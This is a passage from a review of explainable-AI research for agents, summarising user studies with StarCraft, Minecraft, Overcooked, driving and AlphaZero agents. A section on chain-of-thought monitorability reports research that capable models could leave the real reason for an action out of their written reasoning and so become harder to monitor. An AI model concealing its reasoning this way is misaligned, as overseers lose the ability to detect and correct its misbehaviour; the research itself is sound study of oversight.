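Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, compared a bar chart, a list of rules and ordinary sentences in their "Eggsbert" experiment. The experiment concerns an optimisation tool, not a learned policy. The tool searches for a machine's best settings by trying some, estimating how others would perform, and choosing which to try next.

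The 213 participants had to soft-boil eggs with a simulated cooking machine. It had six settings, some of them fixed, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. The tool recommended slightly wrong values, and participants had up to five attempts to correct them. After each attempt they learned whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

Every participant cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation of which settings to leave alone and how to adjust the others. Each format had 71 participants. Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. The three formats did not differ significantly in success, number of attempts, perceived understanding or trust.

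Some of the increase from 29% to 54% may be due to practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first. With 71 people per format and three eggs each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between formats.

Still, the result is compatible with the highway study. The egg explanations were short pieces of advice, such as to leave three settings alone and keep three others within given ranges. Readers needed all of the advice for the egg in front of them, whereas readers in the highway study had to find the part of the policy that applied to the current traffic. Format may matter little for a few instructions but much more for a description with many branches. The egg cooks also learned what to do themselves, rather than what an agent will do.

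### Causal answers to "why" and "why not"

Text that a template produces from a decision tree tells people when an agent takes an action but not what the action is for. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, add the purpose with a causal model, which represents how each action affects the world and how those effects lead to reward. They tested it with an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The method has four steps:

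1. A person draws a graph of which quantities influence which others, and through which actions. For example, building supply depots leads to more supply depots, which allow a larger army, which destroys more of the enemy's units and buildings.
2. While the agent trains, a program uses its recorded experience to estimate how much each action changes each quantity.
3. To answer a "why" question, the program follows the graph from the action to the reward. It keeps the beginning and end of this chain and leaves out any steps in the middle, so that the answer stays short.
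4. To answer a "why not" question, it also follows the chain for the action the agent didn't take, and reports where the two differ.

A player might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and the model estimates that a barracks would be the better choice if the agent had three. A template turns this comparison into a sentence explaining that more supply depots would help the agent reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

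Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly into four groups. All participants watched five clips of the agent. Three groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions, and the fourth received no explanations. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, for a maximum of 16.

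| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which quantity the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

People given the standard causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation or the simpler text about which quantity would increase. People given the more detailed causal version did not score significantly higher than either of those groups. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the scores of the first two groups look better than they are. The averages barely changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know". With that scoring, people predicted about 68% of actions correctly with causal explanations and 53% with none.

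This test was harder than the one in the highway study because participants had to apply what they had learned to new clips. In half of the questions they also had to combine parts of different explanations, and they did only slightly worse on those.

The benefit seems to have come from the content of the explanations. Both the causal explanations and the simpler ones consisted of a sentence and a diagram, but people learned more when the explanation connected the action to the agent's goal. Because both kinds included a diagram, the study can't show whether text would work without one. As in the highway study, explanations had no significant effect on trust.

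### Fluent text that doesn't match the policy

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this method but points out that its explanations may not give the agent's actual reasons for choosing an action. The causal model represents the environment, so the explanations give reasons why the action would be a good idea.

The delivery robot shows how misleading this can be. A person drawing its causal graph would probably include that charging fills the battery, that a full battery allows more deliveries, and that deliveries earn reward. They would leave out the light, because it affects none of these. If the owner asked why the robot was charging in a dark corridor at 80% battery, the answer based on this graph would be that a fuller battery allows more deliveries. That is true, but the robot is charging only because the light is off.

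*Distal Explanations* tries to get closer to the agent's reasons by taking them from a surrogate decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour. The tree has no more leaves than the agent has actions, which keeps explanations short. The method then removes any condition that isn't on the action's causal chain and adds the later action that the current one makes possible. For example, the agent trains soldiers so that it can attack.

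Removing irrelevant conditions makes the explanation of a sensible agent clearer, but it would remove the fault from the delivery robot's explanation. The robot has two actions, so its tree would be the two-leaf one that ignores the light. Even if a larger tree included the light, the program would delete that condition because the light has no bearing on deliveries.

The surrogate also has to match the agent. Across six test environments, the small tree's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions ranged from 68% for a simulated walking robot to 97% in StarCraft II, and was 73% for landing a spacecraft. The template would produce equally smooth sentences about all of these agents, so readers could not tell from the wording when the tree often disagrees with the agent.

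In a study with 90 participants, the new explanations did help people. Each person saw three scenarios, one with the new explanations, one with the older causal ones and one with none:

| Scenario | New explanations | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an agent that fights an enemy | 60% | 38% |
| Predict an agent that rescues a missing unit | 80% | 62% |
| Choose one's own next action to help an agent build | 81% | 46% |

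The new explanations were significantly better than the older causal ones only in the building task, where people given the older ones chose correctly 50% of the time. Knowing what the agent aims to do next is especially useful to someone who has to prepare for it.

#### Text written by a language model

A language model can write more natural explanations than a template, but their accuracy depends on the information it is given. In the egg experiment, GPT-4 received the optimisation tool's output and rewrote it according to a fixed pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues then checked the text by hand. Checking by hand is practical for a few explanations written in advance, but not for an agent that explains thousands of decisions as it makes them.

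If a language model sees only the situation and the action, it has to guess the reason, and it will tend to guess one that would make sense for a person. Suppose the delivery robot turns back in the dark corridor at 80% battery, and its owner receives one of these explanations:

| Explanation | Easy to read | What it implies the robot would do with the light on | Matches the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
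| "Battery ≥ 30: true. Light = 1: false. Output: charge." | No | Deliver | Yes |
| "I'm topping up so that I don't run out of power on the way to the next parcel." | Yes | Charge | No |
| "I'm charging because the light is off." | Yes | Deliver | Yes |

The owner can tell from the wording which explanations are easy to read, but not which are accurate. They could find out by turning on the light. The robot would then set off with its parcel even though its battery was no fuller, which would refute the second explanation.

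Testing people's predictions at low battery would not reveal the error, because someone who believed the second explanation would correctly predict that the robot charges at 20%.

### Reasoning written before an action

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

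The text a model writes as it reasons can count as an explanation, because it may give somebody the reasons for an action, but it differs from an account that a separate program writes afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes it as a form of working memory. On tasks that need a long series of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, so the text is part of how it reaches its decision.

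That argument doesn't cover short decisions. The delivery robot's rule takes only two checks, and a language model could easily do both without writing anything down. If such a model controlled the robot and wrote "The light is off, so I should charge", the owner would discover the habit immediately. But the model could also write that it wanted to be careful with its battery, even though the light determined its choice.

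How much a model's reasoning reveals also depends on training. Several studies had reported that the reasoning becomes more informative early in a common kind of training, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested several families of models in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* and found that this improvement depends strongly on the training data and does not always occur.

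OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect models' written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, could increase their control over what they wrote. A model with both abilities could leave the real reason for an action out of its written reasoning. The researchers call these two measures imperfect stand-ins for how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading it.

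*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish separate figures for how natural and how faithful the reasoning is, along with two measures of how well it helps people detect problems. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

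## How expertise and time pressure change what people learn

An engineer at a desk and a porter pushing a trolley past the delivery robot might both want to know what the robot is doing. The engineer can study a decision tree for ten minutes, but the porter has a second or two and mainly needs to know whether the robot is about to turn around.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, argue that designers should work out who needs an explanation before choosing a method. They distinguish people partly by how much they know about the task and about the technology. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program knows a lot about medicine but may know little about software, and the opposite may be true of the program's developer. People making decisions in real time need explanations they can absorb quickly and act on. Dhar and colleagues illustrate this advice with an imagined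 case rather than a user study.

Participants in the StarCraft and Ms. Pac-Man studies only had to watch an agent and answer questions. Someone working alongside an agent has to read the explanation while doing their own work, so even an accurate and clear explanation may take more time than it saves.

### Building a house with an agent

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build an 89-part house in Minecraft with an agent's help. The agent gathered wood and stone, crafted some items and left them in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

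The agent used two small decision trees, each with four end points. It used the first to guess what the person was doing and the second to choose its next job based on that guess. The second tree had five versions for different stages of building the house. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot with 30 people to make the agent cooperative, so no part of the policy came from training.

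The display had three versions. One had no explanation, one showed a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one showed the full trees with the current branches highlighted. The status message covered a single decision, while the trees covered the whole policy for that stage of the job. All three versions also showed the game from the agent's point of view.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes the game stopped for questions about what was happening, how the agent made its decisions, and what it would do next or in a different situation. The explanations made no significant difference to answers about what was happening, presumably because people could already see both players' screens. Both the status messages and the trees helped people answer questions about how the agent made its decisions, but the trees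 helped more. Only the trees significantly improved predictions of what the agent would do.

People therefore learned most from the trees when they only had to watch. The second experiment tested whether this helped them work faster. Its 30 participants all had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each person first built the house alone, then built it once with each version of the display, in random order, as quickly as possible. The solo times fell into two clusters, and the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

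Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with the trees or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Half the participants saw explanations of both the agent's choice of job and its guess about what they were doing, and the other half saw only the first. Experts who saw both were slower than those who saw only the first.

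Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent already behaved much as experts expected, so they spent time reading about it and learned little. The extra delay when people were given more information fits this explanation. However, the researchers divided participants into groups only after seeing their solo times, and the groups were small. "Expert" here means a fast Minecraft player, not someone who knows about AI or reads decision trees well, so the earlier finding that computing experience may affect how well people use trees concerns a different kind of expertise.

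The second experiment didn't test what the builders understood. The experts may have learned as much from the trees as the people in the first experiment and still lost time. The novices may have used each status message to decide what to do next without learning the agent's rules. A porter who sees "Charging" on the delivery robot's display can expect it to turn around, but could read that message many times without learning that the light matters.

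Participants believed they were working with three different agents, although all three ran the same program. They rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. The experts' ratings were similar to the novices', so experts seem to have thought more highly of an agent whose explanations slowed them down. Gyevnar and Towers call an explanation's ability to change what people do its *actionability*, and here the explanations changed the experts' behaviour for the worse.

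### Messages from a learned policy

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) ran a similar test with an agent that used a learned policy. The agent and a person play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup in a cramped kitchen.

The policy has two levels. A network called the manager picks one of 12 subtasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a second network, the worker, makes the moves that carry it out. A program can turn the manager's choice directly into a sentence, so the explanation needs no surrogate. It reports which subtask the manager picked, which is part of the actual decision, but not why the manager picked it.

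The manager chooses again at every step of the game. When the researchers displayed every choice to eight students in a pilot, the students found the messages overwhelming. The final system produced a message only in four situations:

- The person was in the agent's way.
- The agent had chosen a subtask that was essential for progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup.
- The agent had travelled a certain distance since the last message.
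- The manager had switched to a new subtask.

Messages were at least six seconds apart. One group read them in a bar at the bottom of the screen, another heard a computer voice speak the same words, and a third got no messages. Each person played four 80-second sessions. The results for the 38 participants were:

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average game score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
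| Average improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The two groups that received messages had a combined average of 114 points, compared with 125 for the group that received none, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions. One was watching the middle of the screen and noticed them only in the last session. The text group's results therefore partly reflect people who weren't reading the messages.

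Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, because scores rose by 9.3 points per session with messages and 4.6 without. This difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.087). But if the game scores are averages over all four sessions, these trends imply that the groups with messages started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 points behind. They may have improved faster because the messages distracted them at first, or because they happened to include weaker players.

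#### Why speech lowered the bond

People who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent than people in either of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Of the 13 ratings the researchers analysed, this was the only one that differed significantly between groups after they corrected for the number of tests. Speech didn't make the game feel significantly more demanding than text did, so mental effort doesn't seem to explain the result.

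Fernandes and Sardinha's explanation is that a spoken intention sounds like a commitment from a partner, but this policy isn't bound by its earlier choices. The manager might choose to fetch an onion, the voice would announce it, and a moment later the manager might choose something else. Each announcement was accurate when the program produced it, but the agent's next moves could contradict it. A participant in the text group also noticed this and wrote that the agent said it "was going to do A and then did B or C". People who got no messages, one of whom wrote "I think we became friends", had no announcements to compare with the agent's behaviour.

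The delivery robot could disappoint a porter in the same way. Suppose it announces "I'm taking this parcel upstairs" in a lit corridor, but the light goes out a second later and the robot turns back to its charger. The porter, who has already moved the trolley out of its way, would reasonably conclude that its announcements are unreliable. A message such as "I'm taking this parcel upstairs unless the light goes out" would be more useful because it tells the porter what would change the robot's plan.

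The Minecraft study offers some indirect support for this account. That agent finished each job before choosing another, so its behaviour matched its status messages, and people felt closer to it when it sent them. But the two studies also used different games, and the Minecraft messages were all written.

A direct test would compare spoken messages from this agent with spoken messages from an agent that finishes what it announces. Without that comparison, the voice itself remains a possible cause, since an unnatural voice might lower the bond whatever the agent did. Each participant's web browser produced the speech, and the quality varied between browsers.

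The experiment was also too small to reliably detect the observed difference between messages and no messages, which was about 0.5 standard deviations. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations, which is large. The messages could have made performance moderately worse or had no effect, and either could easily have produced this result. Most participants were keen gamers (their average self-rated familiarity with video games was 8.1 out of 10), so the study can't show whether novices would benefit as they did in Minecraft. Participants didn't have to predict the agent's behaviour, so what they learned about its policy is unknown.

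### Preferred explanations and useful ones

If people differ, a system could adapt its explanations to each person, but it would have to choose between the format a person likes and the one they use best. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) first compared three formats with 30 people, then tested ways to choose among the formats.

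Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. At each junction, a program suggested a direction and justified it with a sentence, a picture with relevant areas highlighted, or a decision tree with one branch highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were the opposite of the best direction. In those cases, the explanation mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather, which the researchers had taught participants to recognise as a sign of bad advice.

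The program found its routes with an ordinary shortest-path search, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. The experiment therefore measured how well people spot a known warning sign in each format, not how well they learn how a trained policy behaves.

Participants liked sentences best, then pictures, then trees, with significant differences between all three. They accepted bad advice significantly less often with sentences than with pictures. Trees took longest to read, but people using them were less likely to follow one mistake immediately with another. Silva and colleagues think trees make it easier for people to see what they misunderstood. In their highway study, Tambwekar and Gombolay found a similar difference between what people like and what helps them.

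When the researchers grouped participants by their favourite format, they found no sign that people did best with the one they preferred. People's opinions may still partly reflect how well explanations work. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a questionnaire about explanations with 286 people and found that its scores correlated with measures of trust and performance. But a correlation across many people doesn't mean that each person can pick the format that suits them.

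#### Adapting the format to the person

The adaptive system keeps two records for each format: how often the person said they didn't want to see it again, and how often they took a wrong turn while using it. From each record it calculates

v = −(n₋ × n / n₊) / k

Here n is the number of times the person has used the format, n₋ is the number of bad outcomes, n₊ is the number of good ones, and k is the number of formats with at least one bad outcome. The system converts these scores into probabilities in proportion to e^v, so it shows a format less often the worse its record. This produces one set of probabilities based on preferences, P, and another based on performance, T. The system then mixes them:

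B = λP + (1 − λ)T

A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. λ is high if the predicted probability that they will choose the best direction is high, and low if that probability is low. People therefore tend to get the format they like when they are likely to choose correctly anyway, and the format that works for them when they are likely to make a mistake.

For example, suppose the only formats are sentences and trees, and a driver has used each ten times. The driver has rejected trees four times but never sentences, and has made one wrong turn with trees and three with sentences. The system would show a tree about 0.1% of the time if it used only preferences, and 83% of the time if it used only performance. With λ = 0.9, it would show a tree at 8% of junctions, and with λ = 0.2, at 66%.

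In the second experiment, each of 60 people used this balanced system and one of four alternatives. Three of the alternatives chose formats at random, by preference alone or by performance alone, and the fourth always used sentences. The researchers had made all the explanations slightly more complicated because some earlier participants found them too easy to memorise.

People accepted significantly less bad advice with the balanced system than when formats were chosen randomly or by preference. During the drive, they gave more positive feedback when the system followed their preferences. But afterwards they tended to say the balanced system had suited their preferences better, though this difference wasn't significant. They also gave good ratings at the end to the system that ignored preferences entirely. People seem to have judged how well a system accommodated them partly by how well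 they were doing.

The balanced system did not differ significantly from sentences alone. Silva and colleagues conclude that an adaptive system can match the best single format without anyone having to identify that format in advance. This is plausible, but an even split would leave only about 15 people in each comparison, too few to rule out a meaningful difference. The result also weakens the case that different people need different formats, since giving everyone sentences worked about as well as adapting to each person.

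Counting wrong turns also poses a practical problem, because it requires information about which turns are right. A navigation program with that information could simply recommend the right turn. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be hard to get outside a simulation.

### Grandmasters who learn from AlphaZero

An expert may also study a policy to get better at the task, without wanting to know how the policy works. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess ideas from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They describe this work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of their 2023 preprint.

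For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. To find new ideas, a program looks for a weighted sum of the network's activity that is consistently higher or lower along the preferred line than the others. It uses as few weights as possible, and each such set of weights is a candidate concept.

Most candidate concepts were not useful for teaching. The researchers tested them on an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this copy on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. Selecting suitable concepts for this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these fitted patterns in human games at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's.

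The grandmasters worked through three phases:

1. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for most concepts.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

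| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero would first move the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then retreat it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later makes it worth giving up the queen. On puzzles based on this concept, the grandmaster improved from zero out of four correct to two out of four.

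The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But if the 13 concepts are the sample, eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of people who studied other material. The researchers ran a control with the earlier copy of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions chosen to illustrate a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but they didn't repeat this comparison with the grandmasters. They also assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty.

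The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. After seeing a dozen solutions that break the usual principles of chess, a strong player might reject the natural move in the next puzzle without understanding any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

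The test resembles a prediction test, because the correct answer was the move AlphaZero preferred. When a policy plays better than the student, learning to predict its moves also helps the student play better. But learning from a policy and learning to predict it have different results when the policy has a fault. A new robot that learned from the delivery robot's example would pick up its habit of charging in the dark, while an owner who learned *about* the robot would know to correct that habit.

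These experts also had much more to gain from an explanation than the fast builders in Minecraft. AlphaZero's moves surprised them, and they could analyse each position at length, whereas the builders worked under time pressure with an agent that mostly did what they expected. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters for their ability to recognise a pattern from a few examples, and expect that other players may need a different kind of teaching.
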